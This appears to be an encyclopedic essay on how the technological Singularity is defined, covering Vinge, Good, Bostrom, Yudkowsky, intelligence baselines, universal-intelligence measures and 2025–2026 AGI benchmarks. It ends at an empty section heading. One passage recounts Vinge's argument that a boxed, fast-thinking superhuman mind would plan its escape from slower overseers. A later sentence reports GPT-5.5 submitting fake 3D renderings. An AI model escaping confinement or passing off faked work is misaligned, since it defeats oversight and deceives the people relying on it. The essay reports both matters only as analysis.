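# The Singularity defined as the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and whether the definition extends to alien minds

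## Where the definition comes from and what it says

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a hypothetical event in which technology produces a mind more intelligent than any human. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, named the idea in the early 1980s and gave its best-known statement in a 1993 essay. People have since used the word to mean the event itself, a period of extremely fast technological change, or the point beyond which nobody can predict or understand the future.

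On the *threshold definition*, the Singularity occurs when technology first creates a mind above the human level, however fast or strange the changes that follow. The *acceleration reading* ties the word to the speed of change, and the *horizon reading* ties it to the failure of prediction. People often discuss these senses together with the *intelligence explosion*, a runaway process in which machines that surpass people design still better machines.

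### Von Neumann and Good

The earliest known use of "singularity" for a turn in human history comes secondhand from the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary for the American Mathematical Society, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) described in one sentence a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live. These gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. Near an essential singularity, the function neither settles toward a value nor simply runs off to infinity.

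This is weak evidence of what von Neumann believed. The sentence paraphrases an undated conversation, and Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that a deadline had forced him to write the draft hastily. The sentence also doesn't mention minds. It comes directly after von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in abstract science. Von Neumann spent part of his last years on a theory of automata, so he could easily have linked thinking machines to the singularity, but Ulam did not report that he did.

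The definition's focus on intelligence goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. People would never need to make another invention, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

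Good's definition requires an ultraintelligent machine to far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, although the argument for an explosion seems to need superiority only in designing machines. Good also thought such a machine was less distant than it looks. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a person would be pointless, since it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

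### Vinge's two statements

Vinge applied von Neumann's word "singularity" to the creation of the kind of machine Good described, though he seems to have come to the word on his own and looked for precursors later. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge said he first used "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then published a piece of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the piece a "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

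In that piece Vinge announced that people would soon create "intelligences greater than our own". Human history would then reach a kind of singularity, a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and the world would pass far beyond human understanding. Vinge's evidence came from fellow science-fiction writers, who could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. Anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. So from the start Vinge described both a cause (a greater mind) and a consequence (a world nobody can follow) without settling which one "singularity" refers to, though the black hole comparison suggests the consequence.

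Vinge (1993) gave the full statement ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. In the abstract, Vinge predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. The essay begins with the acceleration of technology, then predicts a change as great as the first appearance of human beings. Its "precise cause", Vinge wrote, would be "the imminent creation by technology of entities with greater than human intelligence". Later writers took their definition from that phrase. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a slightly altered version for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, kept the phrase but added hyphens.

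Vinge saw four ways for science to get there:

- Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users themselves could reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

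Vinge argued, much as Good had, that if people can create human equivalence in a machine, more intelligent beings will follow shortly, though whether people can do so is controversial. His other routes to greater-than-human intelligence all involve human beings. He grouped networks and interfaces under the name Intelligence Amplification and thought this was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because the human brain already embodies solutions to the hardest problems. He wrote that the Internet might bring about the Singularity before anything else. The word "entities" in his sentence is general enough to cover what any of these routes might produce.

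Every route except the biological one depends largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his predicted date on the hardware trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years instead of just saying "within thirty years". He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, that window has four years left.

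Vinge seems to have used "event" in two senses. In the sentence about dates, the event is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. It has the same meaning when he asked what the consequences "of this event" would be, since the consequences are separate from the event. A few lines later, after describing an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control, he gave the name singularity to "this event", a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Here the event seems to include the upheaval as well.

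Vinge described the essence of the Singularity in two different ways. He noted that von Neumann had used the word, but apparently for normal progress, whereas "for me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without superhumanity, there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorb. Later in the essay he imagined how the Singularity might fail to happen. Hardware would grow very powerful and then level off, nothing would ever wake up, and the world would miss "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". A laboratory might build one superhuman mind without a runaway following, which would fit the first description but not the second.

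The remark about von Neumann is probably the better guide, because there Vinge was distinguishing two ideas. In the story of failure, the superhuman mind and the runaway are both missing, so the story doesn't show which of them matters. Vinge also kept to the distinction in the 2001 interview. He granted that von Neumann had foreseen an unknowable future, much as he had himself, but insisted that their notions differed because the fundamental reason for the Singularity is that technology creates something smarter than human. If "Singularity" meant only unknowability, the two notions would not differ. Strictly, though, neither this statement nor the 1993 one is a definition, since they call the creation the "reason" for the Singularity and the "cause" of the change, respectively.

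### The one-line definition

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit founded in 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said humanity would become capable of "technologically creating smarter-than-human intelligence", perhaps by enhancing the brain, linking it directly to computers or developing AI. It called "this event" the Singularity. *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (Nova, 2004) quotes this passage from the institute's account of its purpose, as copied on 26 April 2004.

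By 2010 the verb in the definition had become a noun. The institute's page *What is the Singularity?* (2010), which a blogger reposted on 21 November of that year, opens by defining the Singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". *The Singularity*, a web page on futures studies, attributes the same words to the institute. In substance, then, the definition is at least as old as April 2004.

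Vinge described a change and its cause, the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The institute set the change aside and applied its name, the Singularity, to the cause. The institute also changed Vinge's list of technologies. It gave genetic engineering a separate entry, added scanning a brain to emulate it on a computer, and dropped networks that wake up.

The institute also explained why it defined the Singularity this way. Faster minds and self-improving minds matter, it argued, but the key moment is the arrival of a smarter mind, because that makes the future "genuinely unlike the past". A single mind "significantly beyond the humanly possible level" would be enough, without a long series of further improvements. This is almost purely the threshold definition, but it is not quite consistent. A machine slightly brighter than the brightest living person is smarter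 than human, yet it may well not be significantly beyond what is humanly possible. Further down, the institute wrote that its "basic definition" marks the point at which the ability to extrapolate breaks down. This brings back the horizon reading, although the one-line definition does not include extrapolation.

Unlike the institute, Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defines the term as a radical discontinuity in human history, triggered by the emergence of AIs "comprehensively more intelligent than humans". Under this definition, the creation of a greater-than-human mind is again a cause of the Singularity rather than the Singularity itself, and the mind must be an AI.

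### The 1998 debate

Some years earlier, the economist Robin Hanson had tried to get Vinge to be more precise. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) complained that conversations about the idea rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment, including Good, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Thirteen did, and Vinge responded. An open discussion followed from 6 to 20 September 1998 on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would transform the human condition.

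Much of the argument was about speed. In posts exchanged by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up as the processors behind it get faster, and he saw two problems with this. First, progress had sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years up to about a century ago, although human brains had not become faster. Second, computers had since become enormously faster without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney answered that computers might still be too weak to contribute significantly, and that there was presumably a threshold effect.

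On 16 September Vinge summarized his position in two points. The first was that the creation of superhuman intelligence appears plausible if technical progress continues for another few years. The second was that once such minds existed, progress would become "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He left open what else the world would be like afterwards.

This is much milder than the essay. It replaces "imminent" with "plausible", and "less understandable" allows for degrees, which the black hole comparison did not. It no longer mentions speed. For planning purposes, Vinge listed three outcomes: no Singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. A soft takeoff is gradual, so a Singularity does not have to be fast.

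Hanson conceded the same day, with some irritation. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that the dramatic opinions about dates and speed were not part of the concept and Vinge was not willing to defend them. The complaint is fair if the concept is treated as a forecast, because two such modest points give a critic very little to dispute. For a definition, claiming so little is an advantage, because it would still make sense to ask whether a superhuman mind had come into existence even if Hanson were right about every detail of growth rates.

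### Rival meanings

In a comment for the same debate, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked which of Vinge's beliefs were part of the concept of the Singularity and which were only beliefs about it. He separated three claims: that technology will create superhuman minds (*Superintelligence*), that technological development will at some point become extremely fast (*Verticality*), and that nobody can know what comes afterwards (*Unpredictability*). Vinge seemed to believe all three. If Superintelligence and Verticality turned out true and Unpredictability false, one could say either that there was no Singularity or that there was one and Vinge had misjudged its nature. Bostrom called the choice between these descriptions a purely verbal question, but one worth clearing up so that people do not talk past one another.

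One answer is that the word refers to all three claims together. Each claim may be true or false, which gives eight possible futures, and the Singularity happens only in the one where all three are true. If people could forecast a superhuman mind's conduct fairly well, for example, no Singularity would have taken place. The other answer defines the word by one claim and treats the other two as predictions about the event, so the Singularity can happen even if those predictions fail. The threshold definition does this with Superintelligence as the defining claim, which means the Singularity happens in four of the eight futures. In one of them, a superhuman mind exists, but growth carries on as before and anybody can see what is coming.

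Bostrom leaned toward the second answer. He expected nanotechnology without superintelligence to bring very fast progress but no singularity, and thought superintelligence might bring one even without nanotechnology. He also thought it unfortunate that some people had made Unpredictability a defining feature.

The definition now matters for judging claims that the singularity has begun. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declared that the world was in the singularity, and described the transition as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has placed humanity only in its foothills. The two may agree on the facts and differ only in how they use the word. Altman's description fits the acceleration reading. A smooth curve can also cross a threshold, but someone has to specify the threshold, and to make the same announcement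 on the threshold definition Altman would have to identify a system and show that it exceeds human intelligence.

Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who also took part in the 1998 debate, passed on a different classification by the futurist Anders Sandberg. In the *Transcension*, people become more than human, by augmentation or by uploading their minds into computers, and turn into something unknowable. The *Inflexion Point* is where progress, which follows an S-shaped curve, starts to slow down. The *Wall*, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which events become too strange for anyone to predict or understand much of them. The Transcension is the closest of the three to the threshold definition, but in it humans themselves cross the threshold. A computer that outthinks everyone and leaves people unchanged would satisfy Vinge's sentence, but it is hard to see how it would count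 as a Transcension.

In the best-known taxonomy, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, divided discussion of the Singularity into schools of thought and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

- **Accelerating Change**, the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that change follows curves smooth enough to date the arrival of AI with fair precision.
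- **Event Horizon**, with Vinge as its advocate. Technology will shortly improve on human intelligence, and this will make the future different in kind. The strong version adds that the future is then absolutely unpredictable, because only a mind at least as smart could know what a superhuman mind would do.
- **Intelligence Explosion**, the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that produces smarter minds closes a loop. In the strong version each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges upward until it meets physical limits.

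Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecast for the year 2099 might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Such a forecast contradicts both the claim that this future is unpredictable and the claim that progress will by then have outpaced the old curve.

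The threshold definition is separate from these three schools. The creation of a smarter mind is a premise of both Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion, and a milestone along the curve for Accelerating Change. One merit of the definition is that people can mean the same event even if they disagree about everything that follows it. Its weakness is that it doesn't show why the event matters. Yudkowsky raised this problem with an old Extropian document that defined the Singularity as the inflection point, when technology develops at its fastest. He asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition. The threshold definition also lacks the premises and conclusion that a thesis needs, so anyone who thinks the threshold is important must argue for that separately.

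Yudkowsky took the Event Horizon to be the original meaning of "Singularity" because Vinge coined the word. The *Omni* piece gives him some support. But Vinge insisted that his idea differed from von Neumann's, which counts against Yudkowsky's reading because both men had foreseen an unknowable future. Elsewhere Yudkowsky recalled that the term had "a much narrower meaning" when the institute began. He advised readers to forget the word and focus on the possibility that technology may break an upper bound on intelligence that has held for tens of thousands of years. The advice did not catch on, and the community website LessWrong still lists meanings that range from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

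### The parts that need examination

Vinge's phrase "greater than human" leaves open how much greater, in what respect, and than which humans. Vinge counted a human-like mind that merely runs faster as superhuman in a weak sense. He also thought that, even in 1993, a person with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. If a person with such tools sets the human level, that level rises whenever the tools improve.

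The words "by technology" exclude some minds from the definition. Good mentioned an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a person, and added that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. If so, they still don't count as a Singularity, because nobody made them. In the discussion that Finney and colleagues held in 1998, Damien Sullivan argued that, as far as superhuman accomplishments go, the Singularity has already happened or is under way. His reason was that business firms, made possible by language, money, writing and law, already produce things too complex for any one person to grasp. Whether he was right depends on whether law and money are technologies and whether a firm is an entity with an intelligence of its own.

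Calling it "the" Singularity also assumes that there is only one. Vinge expected the first superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones, and it is unclear why only the first such step should count, or whether the same thing had already happened when human minds arose. The comparison with a black hole makes it less clear what sort of thing the Singularity is, because a horizon depends on where the observer stands, while the existence of a mind does not.

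In 1983 Vinge wrote of intelligences greater than "our own", which compares the new mind with its makers. In 1993 he wrote "greater than human", which compares it with humans, whoever made it. The two phrases describe the same event if humans build the machines, but may describe different events if another species does. That species' machines could surpass their makers and still be less intelligent than humans, or surpass humans without ever matching their makers.

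## What counts as greater than human intelligence

Calling a mind greater than human requires comparing it with particular people, the *baseline*, in a particular respect. Vinge's phrase doesn't specify a baseline, and the candidates differ widely, so two people could agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether the Singularity has happened.

### Four baselines

- **The average person.** A typical adult with a typical education.
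- **The best single person overall.** The most intelligent individual alive, with that person's gaps as well as gifts.
- **The best person in each field.** The leading mathematician at mathematics, the leading novelist at fiction, the leading physician at diagnosis. Nobody is all of these at once.
- **Humanity working together.** Everything people achieve by dividing up work, correcting one another and building on what earlier people wrote down.

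Good's ultraintelligent machine has to surpass the best person in every field. The Singularity Institute's "smarter-than-human" could mean smarter than the average person, the best single person, the best person in every field, or humanity as a whole. A mind that surpasses the best person in every field also surpasses the first two, but it could still be less capable than humanity as a whole, since thousands of engineers together can design an airliner that the best engineer couldn't design alone.

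Suppose all minds lie on one scale, with the average person at 100, the best single person at 200, a composite of the leaders in every field at 300, and humanity working together at 1,000. If the best AI starts at 50 and gains 50 points a year, it reaches 250 after four years. At that point, depending on the baseline, the Singularity happened three years ago, happened one year ago, is one year away or is fifteen years away. If the AI's score doubled every year instead, it would pass the other three baselines within about three and a half years of passing the first. The choice of baseline therefore matters much less in an intelligence explosion than if progress is gradual.

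The human baseline also changes over time. Average scores on intelligence tests rose considerably during the twentieth century, so a machine that could beat the average person of 1920 might lose to the average person of 2020. Enhancement complicates the baseline further. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in *The Singularity* (2010) that people with brain implants would still count as human, at least in the near term, so in one sense their intelligence could never be greater than human. He therefore set the baseline at current human standards. Without such a rule, Vinge's route through computer interfaces could never lead to a Singularity, because the baseline would rise with the users' intelligence. A usable baseline must therefore specify a date and which tools people may use.

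### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhumanity while arguing about safety. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people could confine superhuman machines and safely use their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in at home, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoner, given some years of their own time, would surely find a way out. At that ratio, the masters would have less than three minutes to notice five years of planning.

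Vinge called this fast thinking *weak superhumanity*. *Strong superhumanity* would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster, though he found it hard to describe precisely. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind running very fast. At a million times normal speed, it would live for a thousand years in about nine hours, but Vinge doubted that this would produce any human insight. He thought many speculations about superintelligence were based on the weak kind, and that the strong kind was a better guide to the world after the Singularity.

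The dog example shows that speed doesn't always make up for a lack of ability, but it doesn't show that anything is as far above people as people are above dogs. Hanson argued in 1998 that the important step had been general language and abstract thought, which people have and goldfish lack. Damien Sullivan similarly compared the gap between people and superhuman minds to the gap between a computer with little memory and one with a great deal. He suggested that a difference in kind would be more like the one between a wristwatch and any computer, and he saw no reason to believe in such a difference above the human level. If Hanson and Sullivan are right, any person with enough time and patience might be able to understand a superhuman mind's ideas. That would count against some accounts of strong superhumanity, but such a mind could still be much better than any person at finding those ideas.

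Chalmers put the levels in a more exact form:

- **AI** is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The first level uses the average person as its baseline, and AI+ uses the best single person. In Chalmers's terms, the arrival of AI+ most closely matches the threshold definition of the Singularity. He measured intelligence entirely by behaviour, so AI+ does not have to be conscious, whereas Vinge's first route to the Singularity involved computers that are "awake".

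Chalmers also assumed that speed and intelligence are independent, so running faster would not by itself make a mind more intelligent. Engineers could someday copy an ordinary person's brain into a computer and run the copy a million times faster. Vinge would call the copy weakly superhuman, while Chalmers would call it only AI. Vinge's answer seems better if the worry is what the copy could do in a week, and Chalmers's if the question is how good its ideas could get.

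Whether a machine counts as AI++ also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, in a way that AI+ does not. Suppose a mouse scores 1 on some measure, the most intelligent human 100 and a machine 199. The machine is as far above the human as the human is above the mouse, so it counts as AI++. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the scores become 0, 2 and about 2.3. The machine is still ahead of the human, so it counts as AI+, but the gap is too small for AI++. Chalmers saw this problem and replied that the measure has to agree well enough with ordinary judgements of intelligence. The threshold definition avoids most of the difficulty because it depends only on which of two minds is more intelligent, not on how much more.

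### A measure for any mind

Even a simple ranking requires some way to compare a person with a machine. Standard intelligence tests were made for people and favour abilities that matter to people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence for any system. They started from the informal idea that an agent is more intelligent if it can achieve its goals, whatever they are, in more kinds of environment.

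In their formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

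Universal intelligence combines an agent's results from every such environment into one number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- **π** is the agent, a rule that chooses an action for every possible history of the interaction. It can be a computer program or a person pressing buttons.
- **μ** is a single environment.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
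- **V(μ, π)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen *reference machine*.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.
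- **Σ** means that the weighted results are added together, and **Υ** is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter noted that intelligence tests already reward this preference. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to define intelligence.

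The formula gives sensible scores to some simple machines. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A simple program that records which actions have paid off, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher. It is much less clear where the human level lies on this scale. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in extremely simple environments, but the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they wondered whether people might score no higher than some learning algorithms.

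Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for calculating K. A search may find a short program that describes an environment, but proving that it is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those run on without ever showing whether they will stop. No general method can determine which programs stop. Better searches can therefore lower an estimate of K, but there is no general way to tell when it has reached the true value. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) states that the definition is purely theoretical and unsuitable for testing real agents directly, and proposes an approximation instead.

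A more serious problem, which would remain even if K were computable, is that the reference machine is a free choice, and a different one can make some programs shorter and others longer. Legg and Hutter pointed out that changing the machine alters K by no more than a constant, which is small for reasonable machines. But K appears in an exponent, so a shift of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

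Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how heavily an agent's score can depend on the weights given to different environments. In one of their constructions, the agent's first action sends it either to a "heaven" with maximum reward forever or to a "hell" with none. They gave this single environment 99.9% of the total weight, so every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. They also proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some choice of weights puts its score arbitrarily close to the top of the scale. They concluded that the measure is subjective unless someone finds a natural reference machine, and nobody had found one.

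Their examples are deliberately perverse, and a sensible reference machine would not rank a do-nothing agent near the top. But a person and a strong AI could score close together, and then even sensible reference machines might rank the two differently. The weights also bias the score toward easy cases. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. A machine could therefore outscore people by beating them at a huge number of tiny puzzles, even if it couldn't run a laboratory.

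The formula does not account for speed either, because each environment stays paused until the agent acts. Vinge's weakly superhuman mind would get the same score as a person who made the same choices a million times more slowly.

*Intelligence Explosion* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, treats intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains, which can take speed into account. An agent optimises when it steers the world toward outcomes that it prefers and that would be unlikely to come about by chance. "Across domains" excludes a chess computer, and "efficient" means that resources matter, so a program that finds a good design by trying a trillion bad ones is less intelligent than one that gets there in ten attempts. This definition is closer to what people usually mean by intelligence, and it doesn't require a machine to think like a human, but it is harder to quantify.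 If a machine finishes a job in a tenth of the time a person takes but uses a thousand times the energy, we have to decide how many kilowatt-hours an hour is worth before we can call the machine more efficient.

### Minds without a common scale

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Hanson questioned whether minds can be ranked on a single scale. Vinge had written as if posthumans would be to people what people are to goldfish. Hanson thought this ignored what researchers in computer science, neuroscience and animal studies had learned about the many dimensions of intelligence. Animals have impressive specific skills but little ability to abstract from their experience. Computers of the time were the opposite, with very general capabilities but few useful skills, so it isn't obvious which ranks higher.

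A single scale of intelligence works fairly well for people. Those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this *g*, for general intelligence. Some critics regard *g* as a statistical artefact. Chalmers noted that even if it is real in people, the same abilities need not go together in machines.

In a hypothetical test covering ten domains, the best human in each scores 100. A machine scores 150 in eight of them but 10 in the other two, which might be learning on the job over several months and judging what other people want.

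- The machine's plain average is 122, so it is greater than the human composite.
- Its geometric mean, the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together, is about 87, so it is not.
- If the two weak domains carry more than about 36% of the total weight, the weighted average also falls below 100.
- If someone merges the eight strong domains into two broad ones and weights all four domains equally, the average drops to 80.

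The machine is the same in every line. A lower baseline doesn't settle the question either, because an average person who scores 50 in every domain still beats the machine in two of the ten.

One mind is definitely greater than another if it does better in every domain, because no weighting of the domains can then reverse the result. If each does better in some domains, the answer depends on which domains are included and how they are combined. The threshold definition can therefore strictly require a machine to lead in every domain, or it can use a formula, in which case the date of the Singularity depends partly on the formula. The strict version would, oddly, exclude a machine that transformed science if it were worse than humans at a single skill such as telling jokes.

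Chalmers suggested a way around the problem for people who mainly care about an intelligence explosion. They can replace intelligence with a specific capacity that helps to create more of itself, such as the ability to program. If machines surpass people at programming, and better programmers can make still better ones, that capacity may explode, and other capacities may grow with it. The argument for an explosion then doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, but the definition still has the problem, since a superhuman programmer is not necessarily a mind of greater than human intelligence.

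### How AI compared in 2025 and 2026

A test much like the invented case already exists. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of data on mental tests. They adapted tests made for people and gave each domain 10% of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

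| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

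GPT-5 reached full marks in two domains and scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compared this to amnesia, because the model had to learn its context afresh in every interaction. They warned that the total can mislead, because a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would still be badly impaired. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects more generally that adding the scores together assumes abilities can compensate for one another, so strength in one domain can hide a complete absence in another. A geometric mean would reduce GPT-5's whole score to zero because of its single zero, which seems too harsh for a model that could do so much.

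The framework has the advantage of fixing its domains in advance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this stops a system from passing because the subjects were chosen in its favour. The theory also predates the argument about AGI, although somebody still had to choose the weights and adapt the tests.

A more basic limit for the Singularity is that the framework's top score means only that a system matches a highly proficient, well-educated person. A model that can do the calculus in the test gets the full 10% for mathematics, and so would one that could prove theorems no mathematician can. The scores can therefore show that a machine has matched educated adults, but not how far it has surpassed them. They are also more than a year old, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

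The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI developed the Remote Labor Index, which uses a more demanding standard. Its 240 projects are real jobs that freelancers completed through Upwork. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

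When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 the record was about 16%. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on the ranking of 10 November, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%.

The judges have to be people because AI judges were far too generous, overrating GPT-5.5's work by a factor of nearly three in the July round. In one 3D modelling job, GPT-5.5 handed in fake renderings, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and checking its geometry. The July round also shows that it can be hard to say what counts as one mind. 新智元 describes a setup in which one agent did the work while another played a demanding client and sent the work back for corrections. If that pair counts as a single system,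 it is fair to ask whether the freelancer should have had an editor too.

Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% doesn't mean that it has 41.3% of human intelligence, or that it can do that share of all remote work. The index leaves out conversations with clients and jobs that last for months. AI does best at finding and organising data, writing reports, and working with audio and images. It has more trouble with projects where many files must fit together, such as a 3D model of a house that has to be right from every side.

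The index compares the AI with a different specialist on each project. The freelancers are working professionals, so this is a lower bar than matching the best person in each field, but Fable 5.2 still fell short on 58.7% of the projects. However, no freelancer has to do all 240 projects. An architect who can also master a song, animate a logo and build a web application would be very unusual, and most people would probably complete far fewer projects to a professional standard than the 41% that Fable 5.2 did. Fable 5.2 may well have passed almost any single person in the breadth of paid computer work it can do.

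AI models also fall short in tests of everyday office work. The research group Epoch AI gave models some of its own regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the two in its title, and found that none met the employee standard. Hong and colleagues also explained that AI can beat people on one benchmark after another without being able to replace them because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test.

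Ethan Mollick reached a more generous verdict using a different baseline, defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He had asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. Although he knew of no public instructions, it used the code of two existing apps to work out how to control the keys, and wrote six playable games on the first attempt. Mollick still found important areas where it fell well behind people, but said the gaps were no longer due to simple errors or hallucinations. Because his definition requires only "most" experts and "most" tasks, a machine could meet it and still be worse than some experts at every task and worse than all experts at some tasks.

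AI has surpassed the best individuals most clearly in mathematics. By late 2026 it had proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. It had similar successes in the more mathematical parts of physics. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that the model solved two open problems there. One was the spinless modular bootstrap, which uses a symmetry to work out which quantum theories are possible. The other concerned the Hawking–Page transition (in which hot space turns into a black hole) at weak coupling.

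Whether AI exceeds human intelligence depends on whom it is compared with and in which domain. AI has passed the average person in general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and much of the work people do on computers. It has passed the best person in chess and on some research problems in mathematics and physics, but not in every field, as the freelance projects show. The hardest comparison is with the best single person overall. AI has broader knowledge and is ahead in parts of mathematics, while a very able person may still be better at learning a job over months and keeping a large project consistent, and there is no agreed way to weigh these abilities against each other.

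Solving an open problem is some evidence of how an AI compares even with all of humanity working together, because nobody had solved the problem before. But people may have worked on it for only a few thousand hours, and the AI had learned from mathematics that people had already written. Solving a list of such problems would not be enough to pass this baseline in mathematics, because AI working without human help would have to produce better mathematics than all the world's mathematicians could together in the same period, if they had the tools available at the baseline date.

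## What the words "by technology" include and exclude

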